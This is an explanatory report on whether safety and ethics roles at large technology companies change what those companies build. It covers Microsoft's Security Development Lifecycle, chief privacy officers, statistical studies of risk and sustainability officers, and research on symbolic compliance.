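# Whether safety and ethics missions survive inside large technology companies

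## What safety and ethics leaders do, and what it means for their mission to survive

Large technology companies employ people to prevent harm from the companies' own products. *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, lists the job titles "responsible AI lead", "ethical AI practice lead" and "civil liberties lead". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a "head of safety". This report calls all of them *safety or ethics leaders*. Some deal with harm that products already do, such as a face-recognition system making more mistakes with dark-skinned people. Others deal with catastrophic risks, such as a very capable AI system helping someone build a biological weapon or acting outside its developers' control.

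Safety and ethics leaders all draw a salary from the company whose products they police. People who study the industry, and people who have held these jobs, disagree about whether such leaders change what companies such as Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic build and sell, or mainly reassure everyone else. They disagree partly about the facts, and partly because they mean different things when they say that a safety mission has survived.

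### How the roles arose

The ethics teams grew out of public criticism. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) traces them to a run of crises in the preceding years. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook users' data in election campaigns. Researchers had found racial bias in the error rates of facial recognition and of software that estimates whether a defendant will flee before trial. Journalists and employees had drawn attention to tools for the battlefield and for immigration enforcement. Google had worked on Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, which it later dropped. The *Financial Times* chose "techlash" as the word that best summed up 2018 (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*).

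Companies responded by hiring ethics leaders. The business-software firm Salesforce appointed Paula Goldman as its first Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer, starting on 7 January 2019 and reporting to the Chief Equality Officer. The firm was then under heavy criticism for its contract with the US border agency, and MediaPost's *Salesforce Hires Paula Goldman As Chief Ethical Officer* expected her to have to deal with the issue. Salesforce's own *On Ethics and Ethicists in Today's Tech Arena* openly links scandal to hiring, citing Cambridge Analytica and employee walkouts as background to the industry-wide search for such people.

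Metcalf and colleagues think it too simple to say that a job created by outside pressure could easily turn into one of relieving that pressure. The people they studied were not doing public relations; companies had given them resources to develop new practices inside the firm. Moss and Metcalf, in *Ethics Owners*, describe the task as "translating public pressure into new corporate practices". Companies also had a financial motive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned investors in 2018 that ethical problems with AI products could hurt its revenues.

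AI safety teams have a different history. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the declared aim of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety research as its stated purpose. Concern about advanced AI was part of the reason for founding these laboratories, so nobody had to press them to hire safety researchers. A safety team can therefore appeal to the company's founding purpose, which an ethics team usually cannot do, but this does not guarantee its standing once the laboratory has investors, customers and rivals. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen,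 2026) also reports that one executive would be in charge of both. This could be a promotion or a demotion for safety, and the organisation chart alone is not enough to judge which.

### What they do all day, and four powers they may have

Much of the work is talking and writing. Metcalf and colleagues interviewed one leader at a company that sells software to other companies. On a given day, she might speak at an industry conference, run a closed workshop for her counterparts elsewhere, write an academic paper or review a product. She had also turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guide for deciding which customers to refuse. At an AI laboratory, the equivalent work includes testing new models for dangerous capabilities and writing up the results. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026, wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's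 *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

The leader's influence depends on which powers the company has granted, so it can't be judged from these tasks. There are roughly four such powers, listed here from weakest to strongest.

If a leader who can only advise tells a product team that its speech-recognition tool does badly with certain accents, the team may fix the tool or launch it anyway.

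*Review* is stronger, because the product team cannot skip it. Every launch must go to the leader, and the findings are kept on file. Timing also matters. Ali and colleagues heard from ethics staff that product teams often came to them when a model was already trained and the launch date was close, so any serious suggestion meant rushed work. A reviewer who finds a fault also still needs somebody else to act on it.

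*Blocking authority* is the power to stop or delay a launch, a sale, or a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model). In the companies that Ali and colleagues studied, product managers made the product decisions. The ethics staff mostly lacked blocking authority, so they had to rely on diplomacy.

The last is control of a *budget*, which lets leaders start projects as well as react to other people's plans. When a dataset is skewed, they can pay for a new one or hire people to relabel it. They can also reserve computing time for safety experiments. Leaders without a budget have to ask other teams for help. Some staff in the same study tried to persuade product teams to fund such work out of project money.

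The order at the top is debatable. A leader with a large budget can produce excellent research that nobody uses if they have no authority to block anything, but a leader with that authority and no budget may lack the staff to discover what needs blocking. Formal powers also don't always match actual influence. If everyone knows that the leader would be fired for a second veto, the veto has little more force than advice, while an adviser whom the chief executive trusts may be able to stop almost anything.

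### Four measures of survival

"The mission survived" can mean at least four things:

1. The team exists.
2. The team keeps its staff and its budget.
3. The team keeps its authority, meaning whichever of the four powers it started with.
4. The team changes decisions: the company does something, or refrains from something, because of it.

Each measure on the list matters more than the one before it and is harder for an outsider to check. Newspapers report when a company closes a team, but headcounts and budgets seldom become public. Judging authority requires the company's internal rules and some knowledge of whether anyone follows them. The fourth measure requires a comparison with what the company would have done otherwise, which even insiders may not know.

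The evidence is also biased. Metcalf and colleagues observe that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. The public is therefore least likely to hear about the cases in which a safety or ethics leader succeeded, and anyone who judges these leaders by scandals will underrate them. The same silence also protects teams that have achieved nothing, because they can hint at successes they aren't allowed to discuss.

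An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a company with a popular video app sets up a responsible-design team of twelve. In the first year no feature launches without the team's signature, and the team holds back two features until engineers fix them. In the second year a new head of product complains about delays, and the company changes the rule so that product teams must consult the responsible-design team but no longer need its signature. By the fourth year the team has twenty people, twice the budget and a photograph in the company's annual report. It reviews forty features that year and asks for changes to nine, but all nine launch on schedule without the changes.

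This team lost its authority in the second year, and by the fourth it changes nothing. It still easily passes the first two measures, and a journalist who looked only at headcount would report that it was doing well.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose the company had closed the central team and moved its members into the groups that build the app, an arrangement known as embedding. It would have failed the first measure but passed the fourth if the former members could still get features changed. Staff can also have influence without authority. Ali and colleagues found some who had no formal power but got changes through by persuasion, though their success depended heavily on whom they were dealing with. A company's record on one of the four measures is therefore weak evidence about the others.

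### Decoupling

Sociologists were studying gaps like the one between the invented team's size and its effect long before technology companies hired ethicists. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have so many offices, programmes and procedures that do little to coordinate the actual work. They argued that society has settled ideas about what a proper organisation of a given kind looks like. An organisation that adopts the expected offices and procedures gains legitimacy, and with it money and a better chance of survival, whether or not they make it more effective. But they often get in the way of the daily work, so the organisation keeps the formal structure for others to see while the work goes on according to practical needs. Meyer and Rowan call this *decoupling*.

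Schools are one of Meyer and Rowan's main examples. Parents and officials recognise a school by its certified teachers, approved curriculum, grades and diplomas. These signs don't show what pupils learn, and schools play down the measurements that would. "Schools produce students, not learning," they write. Ali and colleagues illustrate how this gap between appearance and practice persists. The principal can announce a new teaching policy but is not usually in the classroom to see whether anyone follows it. Close inspection might help pupils, but it would also create a public record of the school's failures, so it tends to become a ritual.

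Meyer and Rowan contrast schools with car makers. Customers and governments can examine a car, but faults in a school's graduates are harder to prove. A safety team's success is a harm that did not occur, which nobody can inspect. On this reasoning, safety work is closer to schooling than to car making, and decoupling comes easily. Meyer and Rowan also insist that the confidence people show in a decoupled structure is "in no way fraudulent". Staff believe in it and often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right. In the invented company, nobody need have lied, and all twenty members of the team may be sincere. A charge of ethics washing, the use of ethics staff or language to win trust without a matching change in conduct, often suggests more calculation than decoupling requires. A theory about schools and hospitals in the 1970s cannot establish that any particular AI safety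 team is decoupled, but it does give a reason to examine more than whether the team exists.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In *policy–practice* decoupling, an organisation has a policy but does not carry it out. This would have happened at the video company if managers had launched features without the required signatures. In *means–ends* decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy faithfully, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. This is what happened at the company, where every feature received the required consultation and the app became no safer.

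Bromley and Powell argue that the second kind is now more common and more consequential. Outsiders who demand transparency can catch a company that ignores its own policy much more easily than one that faithfully follows a useless policy. Bromley and Powell list the symptoms as increasingly complicated internal structures, endless reform, and resources diverted from the main goal to monitoring. Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics a likely case because its results are so hard to measure. They met staff who spent time looking for a number to represent fairness when they could have been making products fairer.

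Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, criticize this distinction. They object that a policy that does not work is merely ineffective, and that calling this "decoupling" mixes two problems with different remedies. A company that ignores its policy needs outsiders who watch and punish it, while a company whose policy does not work needs a better one, and enforcing the old one more strictly could just produce more paperwork. That seems right, and it is a good reason to keep the two kinds apart, whatever they are called. They also argue that decoupling may be a passing stage, because critics and colleagues can hold managers to the values they commit to in public. In that case, a token ethics team could grow into a real one, and two years would be too soon to judge it. The research behind this argument deals with corporate social and environmental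 standards, so whether it applies to AI companies is an open question.

### Three views and five questions

One view is that insiders with technical knowledge and their colleagues' trust get products changed or stopped, mostly out of public sight. A second is that safety and ethics roles mainly affect outsiders' trust in the company, not its decisions. A third is that results depend on authority, so the same person will achieve a great deal with power over products but very little if they can only voice concerns.

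In quiet times all three views fit the same facts. A team publishes its principles, reviews some products and speaks at conferences, and everyone can go on believing what they believed before. The views come apart when something puts the mission under strain, and five questions divide them:

- When a company dissolves a safety or ethics team, do its former members carry on the work inside the product groups, or does the work stop?
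- When a larger company takes over a laboratory whose founders had a safety mission, do the promises made at the sale bind the new owner?
- When a board has a legal duty to a mission, can it enforce that mission against the chief executive, the investors and the staff?
- When safety staff want to stop or delay a launch and the product side wants to go ahead, who wins?
- When an employee objects, does the company change course, carry on regardless, or get rid of the employee?

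## The view that insiders change their companies

People who defend safety and ethics leaders argue that these leaders can change a large company gradually, though they seldom claim that one employee can stop it from doing what it wants. They describe the change in three steps. The leader first finds allies, since hardly anyone in such a job can give a product team orders. An ally might be an executive who worries about the company's reputation, or an engineer who has noticed the same fault. Next, they turn their concern into a routine, such as a test or a review that every product must go through before release. Finally, the routine stays after the leader moves on because new employees have learned it as part of the job.

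Sociologists call people who work this way institutional entrepreneurs. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who had recently worked on AI ethics at technology companies, and found them doing much of this. They wrote reusable tools for other teams, standardised the paperwork and tried to get ethics steps into the normal release process. Earlier researchers cited in the paper describe piggybacking, in which ethics staff add their checklist to a privacy review that product teams already have to pass, so nobody has to agree to a new review. Security specialists had similarly built code-testing tools that were easy enough for engineers to adopt without being asked.

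Software security is also where the view has its best precedent.

### Microsoft's software security effort

In 2001 Microsoft had a poor reputation for security. A major vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit) came to light in Windows XP only months after its release, according to Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014). That December Michael Howard, a security specialist at the company who had just co-written *Writing Secure Code*, spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, and left him a copy of the book. Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read and loved the book. He adds that a few days later a senior executive, Craig Mundie, shared his own idea of a company-wide push on security, privacy,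 reliability and business practices, and Gates was "sold on it".

On 15 January 2002 Gates sent all full-time employees a memo that made "Trustworthy Computing" Microsoft's highest priority. He wrote that when a new feature competed with a security fix, "we need to choose security". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full and raised the possibility of "another PR smokescreen".

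Microsoft's next steps took too much time and staff to be only that. A USENIX slide, *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): “Trustworthy Computing”*, cites the *New York Times* as reporting that the company planned for 7,000 programmers to stop development throughout February and take security training. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) reported that work on the next server version of Windows nearly stopped during the month-long course. Product teams then held "security pushes", in which they worked out what an attacker might want from their software, reread their code and tried to break in. Lipner and Howard (2005) write in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that the pushes significantly affected teams' plans, resources and schedules, and would have been much more difficult without active support from top management.

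A month of training is an event, and people forget events. About two years later Steve Lipner and his colleagues briefed the senior leadership and got permission for something permanent, as he recounts in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. This was the Security Development Lifecycle, or SDL, which attaches security tasks to every stage of making a product:

1. At the planning stage, a central security team assigns the product team an adviser (inside Microsoft, a "security buddy") who stays with it until release.
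2. At the design stage, the product team writes a threat model, component by component: what is worth attacking, how an attacker could reach it, how likely harm is and what would prevent it. Features that few customers need stay switched off by default.
3. While they write the code, engineers run scanning tools on it, review it by hand and feed the program deliberately malformed input, a technique known as fuzzing.
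4. During public testing, the team holds a security push on the nearly finished product.
5. Two to six months before completion, the central team, which is independent of the developers, carries out a Final Security Review.

The SDL became mandatory for any software that handled personal data, connected to a network or was likely to be used in an organisation. A stand-alone game for very young children could skip it. Engineers on the covered products had to take security training every year. In eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, Howard said that the process was "absolutely mandatory" and that the directive came from Gates and the chief executive, Steve Ballmer.

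The central team clearly had the power of review, one of the four powers a safety leader may have, but it is less clear whether it had blocking authority. Lipner and Howard write that the final review is meant to show the product team and top management how well the software would withstand attack, not only to pass or fail it. Much therefore depends on what management does with the findings. Still, the review significantly affected which features were switched on when Windows Server 2003 shipped.

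In early 2004 Microsoft published counts of the security bulletins it had issued before and after its first security pushes. A security bulletin is a notice Microsoft issues when it fixes a flaw.

| Product | Before | After | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows server (critical and important bulletins only) | 40 (Windows 2000 Server) | 9 (Windows Server 2003) | first 320 days on the market |
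| SQL Server 2000, a database | 13 | 3 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 |
| Exchange 2000, an email server | 7 | 1 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 |

Each count fell by more than three quarters. The Windows comparison is the most useful because it compares two new products over the same number of days. In the other two rows, the product is older in the second period, so outside researchers may already have found the easy flaws.

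These figures also need care because they are the company's own. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) explains that the company had no "important" rating when Windows 2000 came out, so its staff re-rated the old bulletins by the newer rules. That was the right way to make the two counts comparable, but it relied on the judgement of people who had a stake in the result. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, also saw "many fewer vulnerabilities" in the newer system, according to Computerwoche, but he didn't think much of bug counts as a yardstick. He told Computerworld that it matters more which flaws attackers are going after and how painful the patches are to install. Lipner and Howard thought it "premature" to make conclusive claims on such small samples, although their own conclusion, some pages later, is bolder.

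The routine did outlast its sponsor. Gates gave up full-time work at Microsoft in 2008, and Dark Reading's *Making Windows Secure From The Ground Up* describes the SDL as still running more than a decade after the memo, with critical vulnerabilities in 2011 at their lowest for five years. But in 2023 hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud email and read the messages of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated and in 2024 called the company's security culture inadequate, concluding that Microsoft had drifted from the ethos of the 2002 memo. So a procedure can survive for twenty years while the company gives less priority to its purpose, which is a weaker form of the third step than its defenders usually have in mind.

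### Leaders, attacks and customers

An obvious objection is that Microsoft changed because of computer worms, not because of Howard. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* attributes the memo to a series of high-profile attacks, including Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You". The memo mentions the previous year's viruses, and its main argument is the commercial one that customers won't use Microsoft's new products if they don't trust them.

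Complaints alone, however, had not been enough. Dan Kusnetzky, an analyst at the research firm IDC, said in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) that users had long been "loudly complaining" while Microsoft patched individual faults and left the underlying design alone. A company under that sort of pressure also still has to decide how to respond. Microsoft could have bought advertisements or hired a spokesman for security. It had a better option ready because some of its employees had prepared one. The central team that later ran the SDL existed well before 2002, and according to the memo, the group behind Microsoft's main programming tool had already checked its whole product for security problems that December.

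Howard's story of the book and the weekend probably makes the change look more sudden than it was. He is describing his own part in it twenty years later, and Gates wrote in the memo that he had spent "the past few months" on the subject with Mundie's group. A fair reading is that the attacks made the leadership willing to act, and insiders turned that willingness into a process instead of letting it fade with the headlines. Nobody can measure how much each contributed, but the insiders' share is not trivial, since plenty of companies are embarrassed and go no further.

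It is less clear whether ethics staff can copy the method. In Meyer and Rowan's distinction between car makers and schools, a security flaw is more like a fault in a car, because somebody can demonstrate it, number it and check that it has gone. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Layoffs in Responsible AI Teams* discussed the question in 2023, the year Microsoft closed its AI ethics and society team (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*). Its writer, a former member of the SDL team, had watched a presentation on his first day there about how many bugs the team had managed. Howard had told him that Microsoft didn't require practices that "don't scale". AI ethics researchers, by contrast, often ask developers to stop and reflect, which an engineer can't close as a ticket. He wondered what would count as a "stop-ship bug" in an AI model, meaning a fault so serious that the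 product cannot go out.

Ahlawat and colleagues found the same difficulty from the ethics side. Their interviewees could get product teams to act by presenting a problem as one of legal compliance or product quality. Teams mostly didn't act on concerns that fit neither description, and the result was the "minimum viable ethics" of the paper's title. This is a real drawback of the second step, because a concern becomes a routine by taking a form the company already understands, and whatever doesn't fit that form tends to be lost.

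### Chief privacy officers

Privacy is a harder test than security, because people disagree about what it requires. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two scholars at the University of California, Berkeley, began by interviewing chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders. Mondaq's *Minding the Gap* reports that this first sample covered nine companies. They then extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom, conducting more than 100 interviews in all, some of them with engineers and regulators.

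Bamberger and Mulligan described the results in an interview with the legal scholar Daniel Solove. Two decades earlier, low-level managers without influence had handled privacy, and companies often ignored whatever privacy policies they had. At the leading firms, privacy was now on the board's agenda. It was run by a senior person who dealt with regulators, campaigners and customers and translated their demands into decisions inside the company, which Bamberger and Mulligan call a "boundary-spanning" officer. These firms also placed privacy specialists within the business units, where they could influence a product while engineers were still designing it.

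Privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, although the two countries regulate privacy in very different ways, a result Mulligan and Bamberger call surprising in *The Modern Privacy Function*. In France and Spain, companies mostly treated privacy as a box-ticking exercise. Those countries shared a European legal framework with Germany, so the text of the law can't explain the whole difference. The people in the job and their standing seem to account for some of it. But *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, also by Bamberger and Mulligan, gives much of the credit in the United States to the Federal Trade Commission, privacy advocates, the market and the press. The officers were effective partly because they could point to people outside the company who would be angry.

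Bamberger and Mulligan give Yahoo as an example of a company that changed. In 2004 it disclosed the identity of a journalist, Shi Tao, to the Chinese government, which imprisoned him. Several years later it fought in a secret court against the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data. They say the law did not change in between, but Yahoo gave its privacy and law-enforcement staff more power and money and set up a human rights programme.

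Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for US intelligence, and that its head of security had resigned after finding out. Yahoo called the report misleading. If Reuters was right, the example is somewhat weaker, because what Yahoo's staff had built did not bind a later chief executive.

The interviews are good evidence of how a strong privacy officer works, but weak evidence of how common such officers are. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out the best officers, who then described their own achievements. The legal scholar Ari Waldman, whom Ahlawat and colleagues quote, argues that privacy staff are so constrained that they end up serving corporate surveillance.

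### What larger samples show

Three statistical studies compare companies that gave somebody responsibility for preventing harm with companies that did not, or did so half-heartedly. None concerns AI.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American banking groups, which together held 78 per cent of the country's bank assets at the end of 2007. They asked whether a powerful risk manager reduces a bank's risk-taking, or whether banks, to satisfy regulators, appoint risk managers "without giving them any real powers". The dispute about AI ethics teams is nearly the same.

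They scored each bank every year on six facts and combined the six into a single index. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive, whether they are among the bank's five best-paid people, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent member of the board's risk committee has worked in finance and whether the committee meets more often than average. The outcome they measured was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, which was typically 4.7 per cent.

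Banks that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis did better during it. A rise of one standard deviation, roughly the step from an average bank to a distinctly stronger one, was associated with 10.64 per cent lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the reduction was 5.4 per cent when Ellul and Yerramilli compared banks with one another and 13.2 per cent when they compared each bank with itself at other times. The larger reduction would lower the average loss on the worst days from 4.7 per cent to about 4.1 per cent, which is worthwhile but leaves substantial risk.

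In 1994 only 40 per cent of the banks had a chief risk officer, but by 2008 all of them did, including those that came close to ruin. The officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of cases. Because every bank had the post by then, having one cannot explain why some banks fared better than others, and the differences in the index came from the officer's rank and pay and from the board committee. Banks with stronger controls at first appeared to hold fewer of the private mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, as the theory implies, but the difference largely vanished once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed more fully for the banks' size.

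The main study of chief sustainability officers, the executives in charge of a company's environmental and social record, is Fu, Tang and Chen's *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (Ir)responsibility* (2020). They followed 442 large American companies from 2005 to 2014 and measured good deeds, such as investing in lower carbon emissions, separately from bad ones, such as pollution. Companies with a sustainability officer scored 1.342 units higher on good deeds and 3.338 units lower on bad ones, according to *How to Make the Most of a Chief Sustainability Officer*, an INSEAD Knowledge article that Chen wrote or co-wrote for a general audience. The article doesn't explain what a unit is, so the absolute size of the effect is hard to judge, but the difference was larger for bad deeds than for good ones. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that executives notice a threatened scandal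 more readily than a chance to do good, and the officer directs that attention.

Sustainability officers appear to reduce bad acts more than they increase good ones. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that they mainly improve a company's publicity, and through it the company's ratings, because advertising a good deed is easier than hiding a polluted river. It also fits the case for safety leaders fairly well, since their job is to prevent bad acts.

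The third study, *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006), examined diversity in management at 708 private American workplaces. It combined federal staffing records from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of the measures those employers had adopted. It compared three approaches: trying to reduce managers' bias through training and performance evaluations, trying to help isolated employees through mentoring and networks, and making particular people responsible for results through a plan with goals, a committee or dedicated staff. The outcome was the share of white women, black women and black men among managers.

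Training and evaluations had the least effect, and mentoring and networks had modest effects. Making someone responsible brought the broadest gains. A diversity committee, for example, was associated with a rise of roughly a tenth to a quarter in the odds that members of these groups held management jobs, depending on the group. Training also worked better in workplaces where someone was responsible for the outcome. For an AI company, this would imply that an ethics course for engineers is a poor substitute for making someone responsible for what the engineers build.

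### Whether the companies already wanted to change

All three studies are open to the same doubt. A company may appoint a strong officer because its chief executive has already decided to behave better, in which case it would have improved without the officer.

There is evidence that appointments follow the chief executive's views and circumstances. *Out of character* (2020), a study of Fortune 500 companies, builds on earlier findings that chief executives with liberal politics commit more to social responsibility. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Catch Up with the Good and Stay Away from the Bad*, find that chief executives pay attention to social responsibility when rivals improve their social records and so become a competitive threat. But *Out of character* finds that companies also copy one another's appointments, most readily when a conservative chief executive creates the post.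 An executive who appoints an officer because a rival has one may have no settled wish to change anything. To the extent that appointments are imitation, there is less reason to suspect that the companies would have changed without the officer.

Ellul and Yerramilli looked at what banks did after the Russian financial crisis of 1998, and found that those with the worst losses did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks did. This suggests that each bank has a fairly fixed attitude to risk, which determines both how much risk it takes and how much power it gives its risk officer. The effect remained when they compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the influence of any attitude that stays the same. But this comparison cannot rule out that a bank changed its attitude, and so cut its risks and promoted its risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli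 ran further tests for this and concluded that such changes could not "entirely" explain their results, though they admitted that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

The diversity study also suggests that good intentions aren't enough. Employers that pay for diversity training presumably want more diverse managers, or want to look as if they do, but there was less progress after training than after employers set up committees. A sceptic can answer that training is cheap and that only employers who mean it will give somebody real responsibility. The data can't rule this out.

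This doubt is less damaging than it looks, because an officer can have a large effect even in a company that was already willing, by holding it to a decision it would otherwise have abandoned. Gates wanted secure software in January 2002, but Microsoft still needed people who knew what a threat model was and who would keep asking for one after he had turned to other things. The evidence gives little reason to expect that the same officer would achieve the same thing in an unwilling company.

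### The case for taking a safety job at an AI laboratory

The careers charity 80,000 Hours has for years discussed jobs at leading AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as a possible way to reduce catastrophic risk, while warning that some of these jobs may do harm.

One argument for accepting a job at a large AI company is that insiders can influence what it does. A handful of companies will build the most capable systems whether or not any particular person joins them. Some safety work is possible only inside, because it requires access to unreleased models or a say in how the company trains them. The group that decides what to test before a launch is also small, so one trusted colleague can make a difference there that they couldn't make from a university.

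The second part of the case is that if the candidate refuses the post, the laboratory will hire the next person on its list, who may care less about the risk. Suppose the candidate would find five serious faults in a model before release and the runner-up would find four. By accepting, the candidate adds only one fault to the total found, but it may be the one that matters, and the runner-up is free to do something useful elsewhere.

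A recruit who worries about helping a dangerous company can say that somebody else would have done the job anyway, so the harm is not really theirs. People who use this argument do not always notice that it also applies to the good they do. In both cases, what counts is the difference between what the recruit does and what the runner-up would have done, so it is inconsistent to claim all the good and disown all the harm.

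The main objection is that safety work helps the company build and sell more powerful systems sooner. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop it as a step towards systems that do what people want. It then helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract a great many users, and ChatGPT's success set off the race that many of those researchers feared. A respected safety team may also help a company recruit, raise money and reassure governments.

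Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that it had sped up AI progress only slightly. He argued that simpler methods worked nearly as well, so companies would soon have had usable chatbots without it, whereas research on controlling more capable systems needed a starting point. This is the argument about the runner-up applied to a technique instead of a person, and it is as hard to check, because both sides are guessing how 2022 and 2023 would have gone without the method.

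## The view that these roles mainly reassure outsiders

People outside an AI company can't watch it decide what to launch, so they judge it by whom it hires, which committees it sets up and what principles it publishes. When a respected researcher becomes its head of AI ethics, customers worry less and legislators feel less need to act quickly. The company gains this trust before the researcher has reviewed any products, and may keep it even if she never gets one changed. On this view, most safety and ethics posts are *reassurance roles*, which mainly increase outsiders' trust and leave the company's decisions much as they were.

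This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The company may create the post because its rivals have one, while vaguely hoping that it will do good. The leader may believe in the job and work hard at it. But product managers carry on as before because the company still rewards them for the same things. One ethics leader told Metcalf and colleagues that these were revenue, launches and "user engagement like clicks". At nearly every meeting of ethics leaders the researchers attended, people discussed how hard it was to get any measure of ethics into annual staff reviews.

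The company's own managers may draw the same mistaken conclusion as outsiders. Ahlawat and colleagues note that this is especially likely where departments work in isolation and nobody properly tracks results.

A sincere leader is more reassuring than a cynical one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has long warned about the dangers of AI, so he could make people trust Google more without intending to.

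### Symbolic compliance

The best evidence that visible structures mislead people comes from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination at work, but in very general terms. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar at Berkeley, studied how employers responded. They set up equal opportunity offices, complaints procedures and training courses. Some of these helped, but many showed respect for the law while doing little to achieve its purpose. Edelman calls this *symbolic compliance*.

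In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a review of Edelman's book *Working Law*, Dobbin explains how such measures then changed the law. Judges had to work out what compliance meant, and company lawyers kept showing them the same procedures. At first judges mentioned a complaints procedure now and then. Later some treated it as relevant, and in 1998 the Supreme Court accepted it as a defence in certain harassment cases. Edelman calls this *legal endogeneity*, meaning that the organisations a law is meant to control end up shaping what it requires. Dobbin, who also worked on the diversity study, writes that "evidence that they work in court" sustains these measures, rather than evidence that they work.

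Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule*, found that such procedures became signs of compliance inside organisations first, and only later in judges' opinions. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, asked whether this affected who won. They took a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on discrimination at work from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded how the judge in each case treated 45 kinds of workplace structure, from complaints procedures to staff handbooks. The study counted it as *deference* when a judge used a structure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether it worked or despite strong evidence that it didn't.

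One of their examples is *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a harassment case from 2000. The employer had a complaints procedure, but it required the employee to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused. It also gave her no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged these faults and still ruled for the employer, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

When a judge deferred to an employer's structure, it hurt employees almost as much as when the judge examined the structure and found it adequate. In the statistical model of Krieger and colleagues, an employee's chance of winning something would fall from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent if the judge deferred to one structure, and to about 23 per cent if the judge examined and approved it. Judges also deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved. Deference occurred in 20 to 30 per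 cent of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 per cent by 1999.

Perhaps judges had already decided for the employer and mentioned the procedure to justify their decision. Krieger and colleagues can't rule this out, since they had only the written opinions, but two of their results make it unlikely to be the full explanation. The effect was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held when employers asked the court to decide without a trial, a stage at which judges must not draw inferences against the employee. Krieger and colleagues conclude that judges mostly didn't notice they were drawing such an inference.

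This matters for AI companies because judges are better placed than most outsiders to assess an employer's procedures. They can read internal documents, and they hear from a lawyer whose job is to point out the procedures' flaws. A journalist or customer who wants to know whether an AI ethics team has any influence has neither advantage. But reporters who cover technology companies are often suspicious of them, whereas American courts, according to Krieger and colleagues, start by assuming that discrimination is unusual.

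### Privacy officers and the engineers below them

*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) applies Edelman's theory to privacy, drawing on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and executives of firms that sell compliance tools. Ari Waldman argues that privacy law contains vague requirements, such as "privacy by design", which companies' own staff tend to interpret as a matter of reducing the company's legal risk. The results are training courses, audits and paper trails, which regulators and courts may accept as proof that the company protects its users. Clear rules don't necessarily help, because many prescribe a procedure and software can produce the record of having followed it. Waldman accepts that many privacy professionals work hard for consumers, but thinks they are "pushing against a powerful tide".

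Waldman's earlier research, *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), was partly a reply to Bamberger and Mulligan, who had found strong privacy officers at leading companies. He examined whether the officers' ideas reached the people who build the products, interviewing engineers and lawyers who draft privacy notices. Many of them equated privacy with giving users a notice or with encryption. Few of the engineers remembered meeting one-on-one with a lawyer or privacy specialist to discuss their work. He argues that users get the engineers' narrow idea of privacy because engineers design the product.

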